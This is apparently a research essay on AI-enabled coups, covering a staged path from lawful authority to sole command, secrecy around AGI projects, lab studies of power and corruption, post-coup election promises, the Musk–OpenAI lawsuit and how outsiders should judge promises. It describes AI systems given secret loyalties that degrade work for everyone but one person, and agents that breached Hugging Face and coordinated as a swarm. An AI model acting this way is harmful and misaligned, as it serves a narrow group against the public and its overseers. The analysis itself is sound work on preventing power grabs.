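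Davidson argues that arms manufacturers don't stage coups because they need soldiers to use their weapons and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. AI could replace the soldiers, and a single dominant supplier wouldn't need to conspire with others. Competition between companies offers much less protection against a head of state who can demand access from all of them.

Davidson thought it unclear whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup by itself. Its most obvious use would be to obtain loyal AI. For example, a president could ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army and whether they were obedient enough. AI that openly obeyed a chief executive could insert secret loyalties into later systems without involving any other human. Secretly loyal AI could then do worse work for everyone except the person it served, or give that person's rivals bad advice,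 which would widen the gap in capability. Treating the three risk factors as independent would therefore underestimate the danger.

### From lawful authority to sole command

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter is someone who at first wants only a bit more power. For example, a head of state might merge the national AI projects into one agency during a tense rivalry with another country. The legislature can refuse to fund the agency, and the companies can go to court. This is ordinary politics, and the head of state may well sincerely believe that the merger serves national security.

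The agency then limits its best models to a few cleared people. Legislators can still ask for independent access, and the staff know what the models can do. Next, AI takes over more of the research and the agency stops replacing people who leave. Each departure removes someone who could have objected or talked to a journalist, though from outside the change looks like a gain in productivity.

The armed forces and ministries then adopt the AI, which takes orders from the lawful commander. Generals, military lawyers and procurement officials can insist that major orders need several people's approval. If they don't, the leader may eventually ignore a court ruling or postpone an election. This might be the first clearly illegal act, and by then the AI has replaced the people who would once have had to carry it out. The leader might only need the machines to disperse one crowd of protesters.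 Davidson expects such a leader to use as little visible force as possible, because it helps if the public still sees the government as legitimate.

People could have refused at every earlier stage, but what they refused would have been lawful and apparently reasonable. Davidson thinks a leader in China or Russia, where the executive is already very strong, has in effect completed the first half of the path.

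A chief executive has no lawful claim to an army, so he or she would have to keep more of the plan secret than a head of state would. The first obstacle is employees. A company could not expect hundreds of them to keep quiet about a coup, so its plan would depend heavily on replacing them. Outside auditors, military buyers and rival companies could still discover the plan later. But a company has its own AI from the start, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in development to get exclusive access.

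Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He imagined two unlikely steps, each with perhaps a 40% chance, which would give 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come through either a president or a company. Davidson has studied the problem closely, and his estimate mainly shows that he considers a coup unlikely but well within the range of probabilities that governments prepare for.

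### Who commands and who can remove the commander

The type of institution affects both who can give the AI orders and who can dismiss that person.

| Type of project | Who can command the AI | Who can remove the commander |
|---|---|---|
| State | The head of state, usually through an agency director | Voters or the legislature, depending on the constitution |
| Private company | The chief executive, and anyone with enough technical control | The board or shareholders; the state can also intervene |
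| Joint | Executives and officials, as their contract provides | Each side can replace its own people, but needs a veto to stop the other's |

All the powers of removal in the table assume that the AI will stop obeying a leader whom the institution removes. If it keeps taking orders from a director whom the board has dismissed, the director still controls it. An outsider therefore needs to know who can change the list of people the AI obeys, and whether the person at the top of that list can block the change.

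Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (2026) that a state project has the advantage that citizens can vote a government out. But a state project also gives the AI to a government that already has an army and a police force.

The checks on a private company are its board, which may be weak, and the state, which may be slow to act. Mukunda's Bloomberg column *AI Companies Are Fighting for Governments' Power* (2026) offers the British East India Company as a precedent. The company governed much of India with an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company. Parliament could in principle have restrained the company, but in the 1770s almost a quarter of MPs held its shares or received money from it. Britain took over the company's land and army only after the Indian rebellion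 of 1857, more than ninety years after the company gained the right to tax Bengal.

Davidson and colleagues prefer public-private partnerships to nationalisation, and would like contracts that let either the company or the government veto especially dangerous projects. This could work well if the two remained suspicious of each other, but it gives outsiders no protection if their leaders cooperate against everyone else.

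They also warn against merging all development into one project, because no comparable developer would be left to inspect its systems, and the government and armed forces would depend on a single supplier. But centralisation could slow the race between companies and make theft by foreign powers harder. Davidson told AXRP that current safeguards are so poor that a carefully designed central project might reduce the risk of a coup, though he thought several well-regulated projects would reduce it further. Such a design depends on the leader who sets up the central project accepting limits on his own power over it.

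### Decisions inside a small circle

A project could keep its formal checks and still leave most of the people who operate them uninformed. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) predicts that by default AGI will be a closely guarded secret for months after it exists, because leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and governments shutting them down. He guessed at the time that AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while the system sped up their research.

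During those months, a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would also decide what the AI should do if the company's leaders and the government gave it conflicting orders, and whether it should ever defy its instructions and alert the public. These are close to constitutional questions, and the answers would determine how much power the people deciding them would have.

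Kokotajlo expects the White House to be part of this circle, even if the project's leaders are working against the interests of humanity. If the president knows nothing until an employee reveals what is going on, he may close the project. If the leaders have already told him that the technology is dangerous and must be kept from China, he is more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. Honest leaders would also want the president's help with security, so outsiders can infer very little from the government's involvement about whom the leaders intend to benefit. That involvement may make the project harder to stop.

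His historical example is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared losing its funding. Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did. If AGI development follows this pattern, secrecy will mainly keep information from the institutions that could restrain the project.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race, but he now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He also used to think the best protection was for good people to get AGI first, but he now expects even good people would be tempted. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions made along the way and ask the AI how to avoid it. He proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them, while keeping the model weights secret.

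A commenter on the essay doubted that publicity would change much. The commenter argued that whoever sets the AI's goals has the power, and that if the developers inform the president, that power moves to him. There is also no reliable method of combining the preferences of all humanity, so the public can't make the decision instead. This is a good reason not to confuse openness with democratic control, and Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still decide. But the commenter assumes that control is either total or absent. Legislators who know what a project can do might cut its budget or require a second signature on major orders, even without a way to combine everyone's preferences.

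### What has changed since 2025

All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems available when *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared in April 2025. Loyal AI, whether its loyalty is open or secret, must also be deployed in important institutions. At the time, it was reasonable to regard the whole argument as hypothetical.

*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026) discusses exclusive access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic gave access to a small number of customers and then to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their defences first. The post considers this responsible but objects that one private company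 decided, by its own criteria, who could have the capability and who could prepare for it.

Anthropic announced what it was doing, so this was not the secret development that Kokotajlo fears, and the post predicts that rivals will catch up. The post also argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. That seems right, but a small group that shut down a country's networks would still need many people to govern the country.

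The evidence on whether AI agents would be loyal to a plotter is more mixed. Basu mentions that hundreds of AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately but found ways to communicate and acted as a swarm. They were capable enough to be useful to a plotter but not reliably obedient. A leader who understood this would hesitate to replace his guards with such agents, but one who didn't might go ahead and could lose control of the coup to the AI.

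Fully automated AI research would remove the most witnesses. Basu writes that models can already build more advanced AI with little human involvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious, even as he warned that superintelligence is arriving. He said that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Companies can still refuse a government. Mukunda reports that Anthropic is in open conflict with the American defence department because it won't let its models power fully autonomous weapons. For now, a president who wanted to use the army against the constitution would have to persuade soldiers.

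## Lying, self-deception, changed aims and promises that cannot bind

Anyone who still needs soldiers, employees or voters to cooperate has a reason to promise that the power will serve everybody. Such a promise can fail in four ways. The speakers may be lying, or deceiving themselves about why they want power. They may mean what they say but change their aims once they have power. Or they may stay sincere but be unable to bind whoever controls the project after them.

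### Telling the failures apart

Suppose that the director of a laboratory promises to hand its AGI to an international body once the system is safe.

If she is lying, she probably has a plan that contradicts the promise, and other people may know about it. Her messages to a deputy might discuss how to avoid the handover. She might have told investors that they will own the system forever, or signed contracts that make no sense if she expects to give it up. But she leaves little evidence if she confides in nobody, and she needs to confide in fewer people as AI takes over more of the staff's work.

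A director who deceives herself believes her own promise to hand over control, so an outsider would find no secret plan and would have to look at how she reasons. She might, for example, postpone the handover every year, each time for a new reason that leaves her in charge. It helps to ask her in advance which conditions would be enough, and then to check whether she adds new ones after the laboratory meets them. One delay proves little, since circumstances change, but five delays that all favour her are harder to attribute to circumstances.

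An outsider can detect a change of aim by comparing what someone does at two different times. Suppose the director turned down a fortune at thirty-five so that the board could keep its power to dismiss her, and at forty-five she is trying to abolish that power. The earlier sacrifice is good evidence that she was sincere then, but much weaker evidence of what she wants now. If gaining power changes her, the evidence may appear only when outsiders can no longer do anything about it.

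A promise can also fail through no fault of the director. She could die, lose her job or sell the company, and her replacement might never have agreed to a handover. This is part of the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when somebody will later be free to break it. The company's documents and passwords are better evidence of this risk than anyone's character, because they determine who can amend the charter, who can dismiss whom, and who can change the list of people the AI obeys. Outsiders could examine all of this on the day she makes the promise, if she let them.

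Evidence against one of these failures leaves the others possible. Suppose leaked private messages show that the director repeated the promise to her closest friends for years. That would be strong evidence against lying but no evidence against self-deception, since people who deceive themselves would write the same messages. It also wouldn't settle what she will do later or who will replace her. If an outsider had thought lying, self-deception, a change of aim, betrayal by a successor and a kept promise equally likely, ruling out lying would raise the chance of a kept promise only from 20% to 25%. Similarly, a charter that no successor could amend would not show that the director is honest, because she might have written it to entrench herself.

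One failure can also lead to another. A director who has convinced herself that only she can be trusted may weaken her board, which then can't stop a successor who was lying all along.

### Sincere people who abuse power

In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggested an explanation for self-deception and changed aims. People may have evolved to carry out revolutions in two stages. First, a rebel sees that the people in power are corrupt and sincerely believes he would be better. Then he wins, and power corrupts him too, though he never planned this. He has inherited both the moral indignation and the tendency to exploit his position, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

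If this is right, feeling righteous about seizing power is weak evidence that doing so would do any good. Yudkowsky describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". A biased brain also makes its conclusions seem like plain facts, so a person can't find the bias by checking whether he feels sincere.

Suppose that seizing power would benefit the group in one case out of ten. If would-be rulers feel sure of the benefit in 90% of the cases where it is real and in 80% of the cases where it isn't, then the chance that the benefit is real when they feel sure is about 11%, up from 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that sincere conviction is weak evidence when people feel it almost regardless of the facts.

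Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He considered saying "even when it seems" to benefit the tribe, but decided this would be too easy to evade, because every would-be ruler would reply that in his case the benefit was real.

The rule forbids cheating to gain power but not holding it, so a company that gained a decisive lead through honest research would not yet have broken it. The company would break it by using that lead to overthrow other governments. The rule also fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's support for a pivotal act, since destroying everyone else's chips looks like a seizure of power. He might answer that he never thought such rules were right in themselves. In the essay he justifies them by their consequences, arguing that people should not reason that the end justifies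 the means because those who do tend to produce awful results.

Yudkowsky also considers a thought experiment in which murdering one innocent person is certain to save five. One reply is that humans can't have that certainty. He thinks this reply is a dodge, because people can be forced into such choices in real life. Controllers of AGI who feared a rival might believe they faced such a choice. A rule against taking power would be of little use if they dropped it whenever the case for breaking it looked strong.

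Yudkowsky exempts AI from the argument because he regards corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation, which a well-designed system would not have. With a controlled AGI, power could still corrupt the people who give it orders. His view is also less convincing for current systems than for the ones he had in mind, since developers train language models on human writing and could unintentionally pass on human tendencies.

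The evolutionary explanation is a conjecture. The essay refers to historical statistics about this kind of reasoning but gives none. Revolutions may also end in tyranny because some reformers were lying from the beginning, or because more ruthless colleagues took power from them without any individual having changed. Choosing people more carefully could help a great deal if ruthless people tend to win the competition for power, but it will not help much if power itself corrupts.

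### Power in the laboratory

These explanations are hard to separate using historical cases, because people who want power are more likely to get it. Experimenters can instead assign power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with real money at a Swiss business school.

In their first experiment, the researchers picked 162 of 478 students to be leaders. Each leader made one decision about how to divide points with one or three followers in the same room. The researchers exchanged the points for money. The followers had no say and didn't know who their leader was. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which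 gained them 150 points while the follower lost 180. When there were three followers, they shared the loss.

Bendahan and colleagues treated extra followers and the extra option as forms of power. They counted a choice as corrupt if it enriched the leader and left the group as a whole poorer.

| Followers | Options open to the leader | Estimated chance of a corrupt choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
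| 3 | 3 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% |

The second experiment tested something closer to a broken promise. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do. About 97% chose the default or the more generous option, and everyone heard the result. Then 168 of them led for fifteen rounds. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the most lucrative option.

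Most leaders who had said a responsible leader would not take the selfish option took it at least once in the last ten rounds. Only 47% of those with little power avoided it throughout, compared with 19% of those who had gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 39% for the leaders who gained power and stayed at around 14% for the rest.

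Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but extra power worsened their behaviour about as much as anyone else's. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, but it also appeared in those with low testosterone. An outsider who picked the most honest candidates would have got better behaviour at first, with no guarantee that it would last.

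Because the researchers assigned power at random, both groups should have contained the same share of people who never meant their original answer, so the gap of 27 percentage points between them comes from what happened afterwards. But the leaders who gained power also gained a bigger prize, and their selfish choices could do less harm to each person. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. So the experiment can't show whether power changed what leaders wanted or gave them a better opportunity to act on desires they already had. Controllers of a decisive AGI would likewise have an enormous prize and could spread the harm over billions of people.

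Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, tested whether power changes how leaders reason about moral questions. They had 177 leaders play the same kind of game and rated their reasoning about moral dilemmas on a scale from self-interest to concern for justice and everyone's welfare. Leaders with three followers reasoned in a less principled way than leaders with one. This could lead to self-deception, because people whose moral reasoning has worsened may not notice that their justifications have worsened too. However, the evidence that poorer reasoning then led to selfish choices was only suggestive, and having more options made leaders more selfish without making their reasoning less principled.

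The paper opens with a remark by Andy Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who said he had not set out to commit a crime and had thought he was doing a good thing. He may have been telling the truth, but a man who had lied throughout would have had every reason to say the same, so confessions of self-deception are hard to use as evidence.

People can also enforce rules that they don't follow. In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put players in groups of four for thirty rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token they put into a common pot returned half a token to each of the four. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping their tokens. One randomly chosen player in each group could punish the others. Over 80% of these punishers at least once punished someone who had contributed more than they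 had.

A single mistake could meet the threshold of once in thirty rounds, so the comparison between groups is more informative. Punishers who could reduce anyone's earnings to zero abused their position more over time than those with weaker powers. Letting everybody see individual contributions reduced abuse by the most powerful punishers, even though the other players could not retaliate. Showing contributions didn't help when the punisher's power was limited.

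*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found no significant overall effect of a temporary sense of power on helpful behaviour. The effect depended partly on whether other people could see what the participants did. This is evidence against a simple rule that power makes people selfish, but it doesn't directly contradict Bendahan and colleagues, because feeling powerful for a few minutes is different from controlling somebody's pay.

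Power may also amplify emotion and the traits leaders already have, according to a review of more than 400 studies led by Tyler Sabey and summarised in *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026). *Cheating at the Top* finds that the personality trait of dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than power does. If dominant people are also better at getting power, experiments that pick leaders at random will miss part of the danger, because real leaders won power in a competition that favours dominance.

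The small stakes are a serious limitation. Leaders earned about $16 on average in the first Swiss experiment and $59 in the second. Nobody could catch them, and the worst they could do was reduce a fellow student's earnings. Larger prizes should be more tempting, but many people who would take a few dollars from a classmate would refuse to ruin a country. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that stated principles predict behaviour poorly than they are evidence of how many people would become tyrants.

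It also barely tests Yudkowsky's main claim. The Swiss leaders who took the extra points presumably knew that they were helping themselves. They didn't have to believe that a larger share for the leader was good for the followers, and that kind of belief would make a sincere seizure of power hard to recognise.

### Promises after coups

Coup leaders are a closer comparison, because they take control of a state and often promise to give it back. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders present it as a defence of democracy and promise elections as soon as possible. The promissory share of successful coups against democracies rose from about a third before the end of the Cold War to 85% afterwards. Promising elections had probably become more useful to coup leaders, since officers are unlikely to have become so much more democratic in a few years.

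Bermeo follows twelve successful promissory coups between 1990 and 2012. Elections took place after eleven of them, so by the narrowest standard nearly all the coup leaders kept their promise to hold elections. The exception was Haiti, where the general who led the 1991 coup described it as a correction of the democratic process. Military violence soon made clear that he would not hold elections, and the elected president returned in 1994 with the help of an international intervention.

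Coup makers who promised elections "as soon as possible" varied widely in how long they took to hold them. Honduras voted after five months, but by Bermeo's count Gambia (1994), Pakistan (1999) and Fiji (2006) waited more than six years after their coups. Gambia's ruler, Yahya Jammeh, held sham elections in the meantime. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama ruled by decree for over seven years and then won 59% of the vote. Coup makers or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable.

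Holding an election was also much easier than improving democracy, which the leaders had said was the purpose of their coups. Eleven of the twelve coups were followed by the promised election, but Bermeo found a substantial improvement in political and civil rights in only one case, Lesotho, which the rating organisation Freedom House did not classify as free until 2003. (She thought it too early to judge the new government in Fiji.)

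Twelve cases is a small sample, and classifying them takes judgement. The article counts Fiji's 2000 coup as promissory, while Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* lists it as a coup whose leaders did not mention a future regime. In more recent African cases, too, military rulers held elections without losing much control. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how courts in both countries certified elections that turned military rulers into constitutional presidents, without requiring genuine democracy.

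Broader studies of coups suggest that elections afterwards depend heavily on outside pressure. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that most successful coups before 1990 left a leader durably in power, whereas most since then led to competitive elections. They attribute the timing of elections largely to the international community. In *How to sell a coup*, Grewal and Kureshi (2018) studied which leaders of military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 used elections to justify their rule. They argue that officers who overthrow an elected government are less likely to hold elections, unless their country has ties to American military aid.

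Nobody could press the holder of a decisive strategic advantage to give up power by withholding aid or threatening intervention, so the record of coup leaders may be too optimistic a guide to what such a holder would do. On the other hand, a general who gives up power may be imprisoned or killed, and controllers who were safe from every enemy would have one less reason to hold on. It is hard to know which difference matters more, but counting on controllers to step down because they are safe means relying entirely on their goodwill.

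Bermeo's evidence covers what coup makers announced and what followed, so it can't show how many were lying. A general who postpones an election for six years may never have intended to hold it, or he may have persuaded himself that the country wasn't ready, or come to enjoy power. Thailand is the clearest example of a promise that did not bind. The officers who took power in 2006 held a free election the following year and allowed their opponents to win it. In May 2014 the military seized power again, without promising elections.

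### OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI is a hard case because its founders claimed benevolent aims that a court later had the chance to examine. It launched in 2015, and its purpose, according to co-founder Elon Musk, was to benefit all of humanity. He put $38 million into it in its first years and left in 2018. By the time his lawsuit came to trial in April 2026, OpenAI was a company worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

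Musk accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of having "stole[n] a charity". He said the founders had shared a vision of a nonprofit that would guide the development of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. He alleged that Altman and Brockman then used his early support for an altruistic research project to build a business that could make them rich. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

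Musk asked for more than $100 billion in damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the 2025 restructuring that turned OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation are supposed to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

OpenAI said Musk wanted to damage a competitor. He had launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had been close enough to its inner workings in the early years to know much sooner where the company was heading. This mattered, according to The Free Press Journal, because he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment.

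In May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If the appeal judges found he had sued in time, another court might still have to decide the substance of his complaint.

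Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but whether a claim was filed on time doesn't show whether it was sincere. Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when, but the court had left that allegation undecided.

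Of the four possible failures, the record gives the most support to a promise that could not bind. Whatever the founders intended, starting as a nonprofit did not prevent OpenAI from becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. A co-founder and early donor tried to reverse the change and failed. The only outsiders known to have had real influence over the restructuring were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated with OpenAI. Engadget reports that the judge was very reluctant to undo their work. But what the founders promised is still disputed. The nonprofit arm also still exists, and a broad aim could survive a change in legal form.

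It is harder to say whether the aim itself changed. Musk essentially describes a charitable project that turned into a moneymaking one, but an organisation could also seek investors because its original goal had become too expensive for donors. The Free Press Journal puts Microsoft's investment since 2019 at more than $100 billion, over 2,600 times what Musk contributed. The founders would have needed that kind of money if they believed that OpenAI had to build the most advanced AI in order to make it safe, but they would also have welcomed it if they wanted to become rich, so their decision to raise it doesn't reveal which motive they had. Decisions where the mission conflicts with investors' returns would.

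The evidence for lying is mostly about Altman's general honesty. Musk's lawyers cited former colleagues, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who had said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Asked whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him deceptive, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." These accounts are a good reason not to rely on his word alone, but they don't show that he was lying about the mission in 2015, because someone can mislead colleagues and still believe in the organisation's purpose.

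OpenAI's successful defence also makes it less plausible that Altman and Brockman kept the alleged wrongdoing well hidden from Musk, since it implies that he could have discovered it years before he sued. They might still have misled employees or the public, who had less access. The deadline also makes it hard for outsiders to challenge an organisation that changes gradually, because the early evidence is weak and the time to sue may have run out once the change is unmistakable.

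We can't tell from the public record whether anyone deceived themselves. Altman and Brockman could sincerely believe that each step towards a conventional company served humanity, even though those steps could also make them rich. Musk asked for the damages to go to the nonprofit, which suggests that he wanted more than money, but he also stood to gain, because removing Altman and unwinding the restructuring would have disrupted his own company's main rival. He might be lying about his motives, or he might believe that he was defending a charity and not know how much he also wanted to win.

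## What a promise tells an outsider, and what a discovered lie costs

A promise is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere project would make it more often than an insincere one. Almost anyone building a singleton would promise to serve humanity, because broad and narrow projects are both easier to carry out if other people believe the promise.

### When talk is informative

A promise to serve humanity is cheap talk, since the speaker can make it as easily when it is false as when it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker wants the listener to know the truth. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a firm that has a demanding job and an easy one and doesn't know the ability of an applicant, Sally. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she isn't. She then wants the firm to know her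 ability, so it can ask her.

Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and the firm finds it hard to monitor her work. Sally wants that job whatever her ability. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, a less able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one, while the firm gets 0 if she takes the demanding job and 3 if she takes the easy one. She would call herself able, as an able Sally would, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

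A project that might produce a singleton is much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. Other governments would like to stop a narrow project and leave a broad one alone, but both kinds of project want to be left alone.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to do as she said. If you and a friend want to eat together, telling her which restaurant you are going to meets both conditions. A narrow project's promise to share power later meets neither, because the project wants outsiders to believe the promise even if it plans to break it, and their belief gives it no reason to share once it has a decisive advantage.

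A promise between rivals to pause if the other side pauses may do better. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar case with two hunters, who each get 9 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if her partner hunts the stag and 7 if he hunts rabbits too. If she thinks he believes her promise to hunt the stag, she has a reason to keep it. But even if she plans to hunt rabbits, she wants him to believe the promise, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is useless here, but Farrell and Rabin suspect it would help a good deal.

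Speakers whose interests partly match the listener's can be credible if they are vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a speaker, when better informed than the listener, will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. Suppose an AI company's lead over its rivals could be anything from 0 to 100 weeks, with every length equally likely. The company would like outsiders to think its lead is ten weeks longer than it is, which would please investors without alarming the government. Outsiders can't trust a precise figure, because the company would inflate it.

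But the company can credibly say "short" for a lead below 30 weeks and "long" for anything above. Outsiders will then assume the middle of each range, 15 weeks for "short" and 65 for "long". A company with a 20-week lead would like them to believe 30, but it has no reason to say "long", because 65 is further from 30 than 15 is. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 weeks or more, outsiders could no longer trust even this rough distinction.

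This doesn't help outsiders much in judging a project's aims, because the people running a narrow project want to look entirely benevolent, not just slightly kinder than they are. Outsiders may therefore learn more from what a project tells them about its capabilities than about its purpose.

### Signals that cost more to fake

A costly signal is an act that would burden a narrow project more than a broad one. Farrell and Rabin contrast cheap talk with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which able workers get more education than less able workers would be willing to get. The difference in burden matters more than its size. A billion-dollar donation is a poor signal if a narrow project could afford it as easily as a broad one. Admitting inspectors is a better signal, because a narrow project has more to lose from what they might find.

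The loss from sending a signal also has to be large compared with what the project hopes to gain. Suppose a narrow project values outsiders' trust at 100. It would refuse an inspection if it expected to lose 120 by accepting, but would agree if it expected to lose 80. If their trust would let it reach a decisive advantage, however, it might value that trust at many thousands, and would then accept almost any loss that left its plan intact. Signals that work for job applicants may fail here unless they make the plan harder to carry out.

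### Updating on a promise, an inspection and a lie

Bayes' rule shows how much each observation should change an outsider's mind. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the aim is broad than if it is narrow. Suppose an outsider thinks that the two aims are equally likely, so the odds start at 1:1. The outsider then makes three observations, one after another. (All the percentages are invented.)

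| Observation | Broad projects | Narrow projects | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the aim is broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| The project claims to serve everyone | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| It admits inspectors | 60% | 10% | 6 | 87% |
| The outsider discovers a lie | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 57% |

A project's claim that it would serve everyone raises the odds that its aim is broad only to 1.1:1, or 52%. The claim has an effect only because some narrow projects don't make it. That is plausible, since Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Declining to make the claim would be much more informative, lowering the chance of a broad aim to 9%, but very few projects would decline.

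If a project admits inspectors, the odds that it is broad rise by a factor of six, to 6.6:1. Some broad projects refuse because they fear inspectors would leak their technology, and some narrow ones agree because they expect to fool the inspectors.

Then the outsider discovers that the project lied about something important, such as how many chips it owns. The odds of a broad aim fall to 1.32:1, or about 57%. Broad projects sometimes lie too, out of fear or embarrassment, so the lie doesn't prove that the aim is narrow. The outsider should still be slightly more confident of a broad aim than at the start, because admitting inspectors was slightly stronger evidence than the lie. If the outsider had searched just as hard and found no lie, the chance of a broad aim would have risen to 92%.

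Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. The figures for lying must therefore describe projects that have already claimed benevolence and admitted inspectors, and a narrow project that invites inspectors in has probably prepared to deceive them. If 90% of these narrow projects lied, rather than 50%, the chance of a broad aim would fall to 42%. If the lie was about a site hidden from the inspectors, the inspection may have been a sham. The outsider should then drop the factor of six for the inspection, which leaves an 18% chance even if the lying rate is kept at 50%.

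### Why the truth stops working

A discovered lie also makes the project's later statements less informative, including the true ones. Suppose there is a rumour that the project has a secret second data centre, and an outsider thinks it is as likely to be true as false. The project denies it. The project would always deny a false rumour, so how much the outsider learns from the denial depends on how often the project would also deny a true one.

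Before the lie was discovered, the outsider might have put that figure at 20%. The denial would then have had a likelihood ratio of 5 and raised the chance that the rumour was false from 50% to 83%. After the discovery, the outsider might put the figure at 80%, which reduces the ratio to 1.25, and the same denial raises the chance from 50% to only 56%. Even if the project is telling the truth, its denial now does much less to correct a false suspicion.

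A damaging admission would still be believable, because a liar has little reason to invent one. But the admission might also make outsiders wonder what else the project was hiding, so denials and confessions might both fail to help a project with a bad record.

### Whether trust recovers

In *Promises and lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow tested how long this kind of damage lasts. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return.

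The partner was actually a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even in rounds when they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a handwritten message in which the partner falsely promised to return $12. The other half received no message, so their partner returned just as little but had not lied. Before round three, some participants in each group received a promise that the partner would return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

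The lies worked at first, raising the estimated chance of passing in round two by 35 percentage points among participants who got no later message. By round three the deceived participants were as wary as the others. When the partner then began to behave well, the participants who had heard no lies recovered their trust much more fully, and by round six the deceived ones were 36 points less likely to pass. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the gap would settle at 37 points and conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Their conclusion relies on extending a model well beyond seven rounds, and the 37-point estimate has a standard error of 17 points.

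If the partner had not lied before, a new promise raised the chance that a participant would pass money in round three by 58 percentage points. After deception, this effect was 51 points smaller, so the promise hardly helped. In later rounds, the promise made no measurable difference in either group, presumably because participants could judge the partner by its behaviour. The apology had no significant effect on recovery, but it expressed regret only for taking the money and did not mention the lie. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a more specific apology might have worked.

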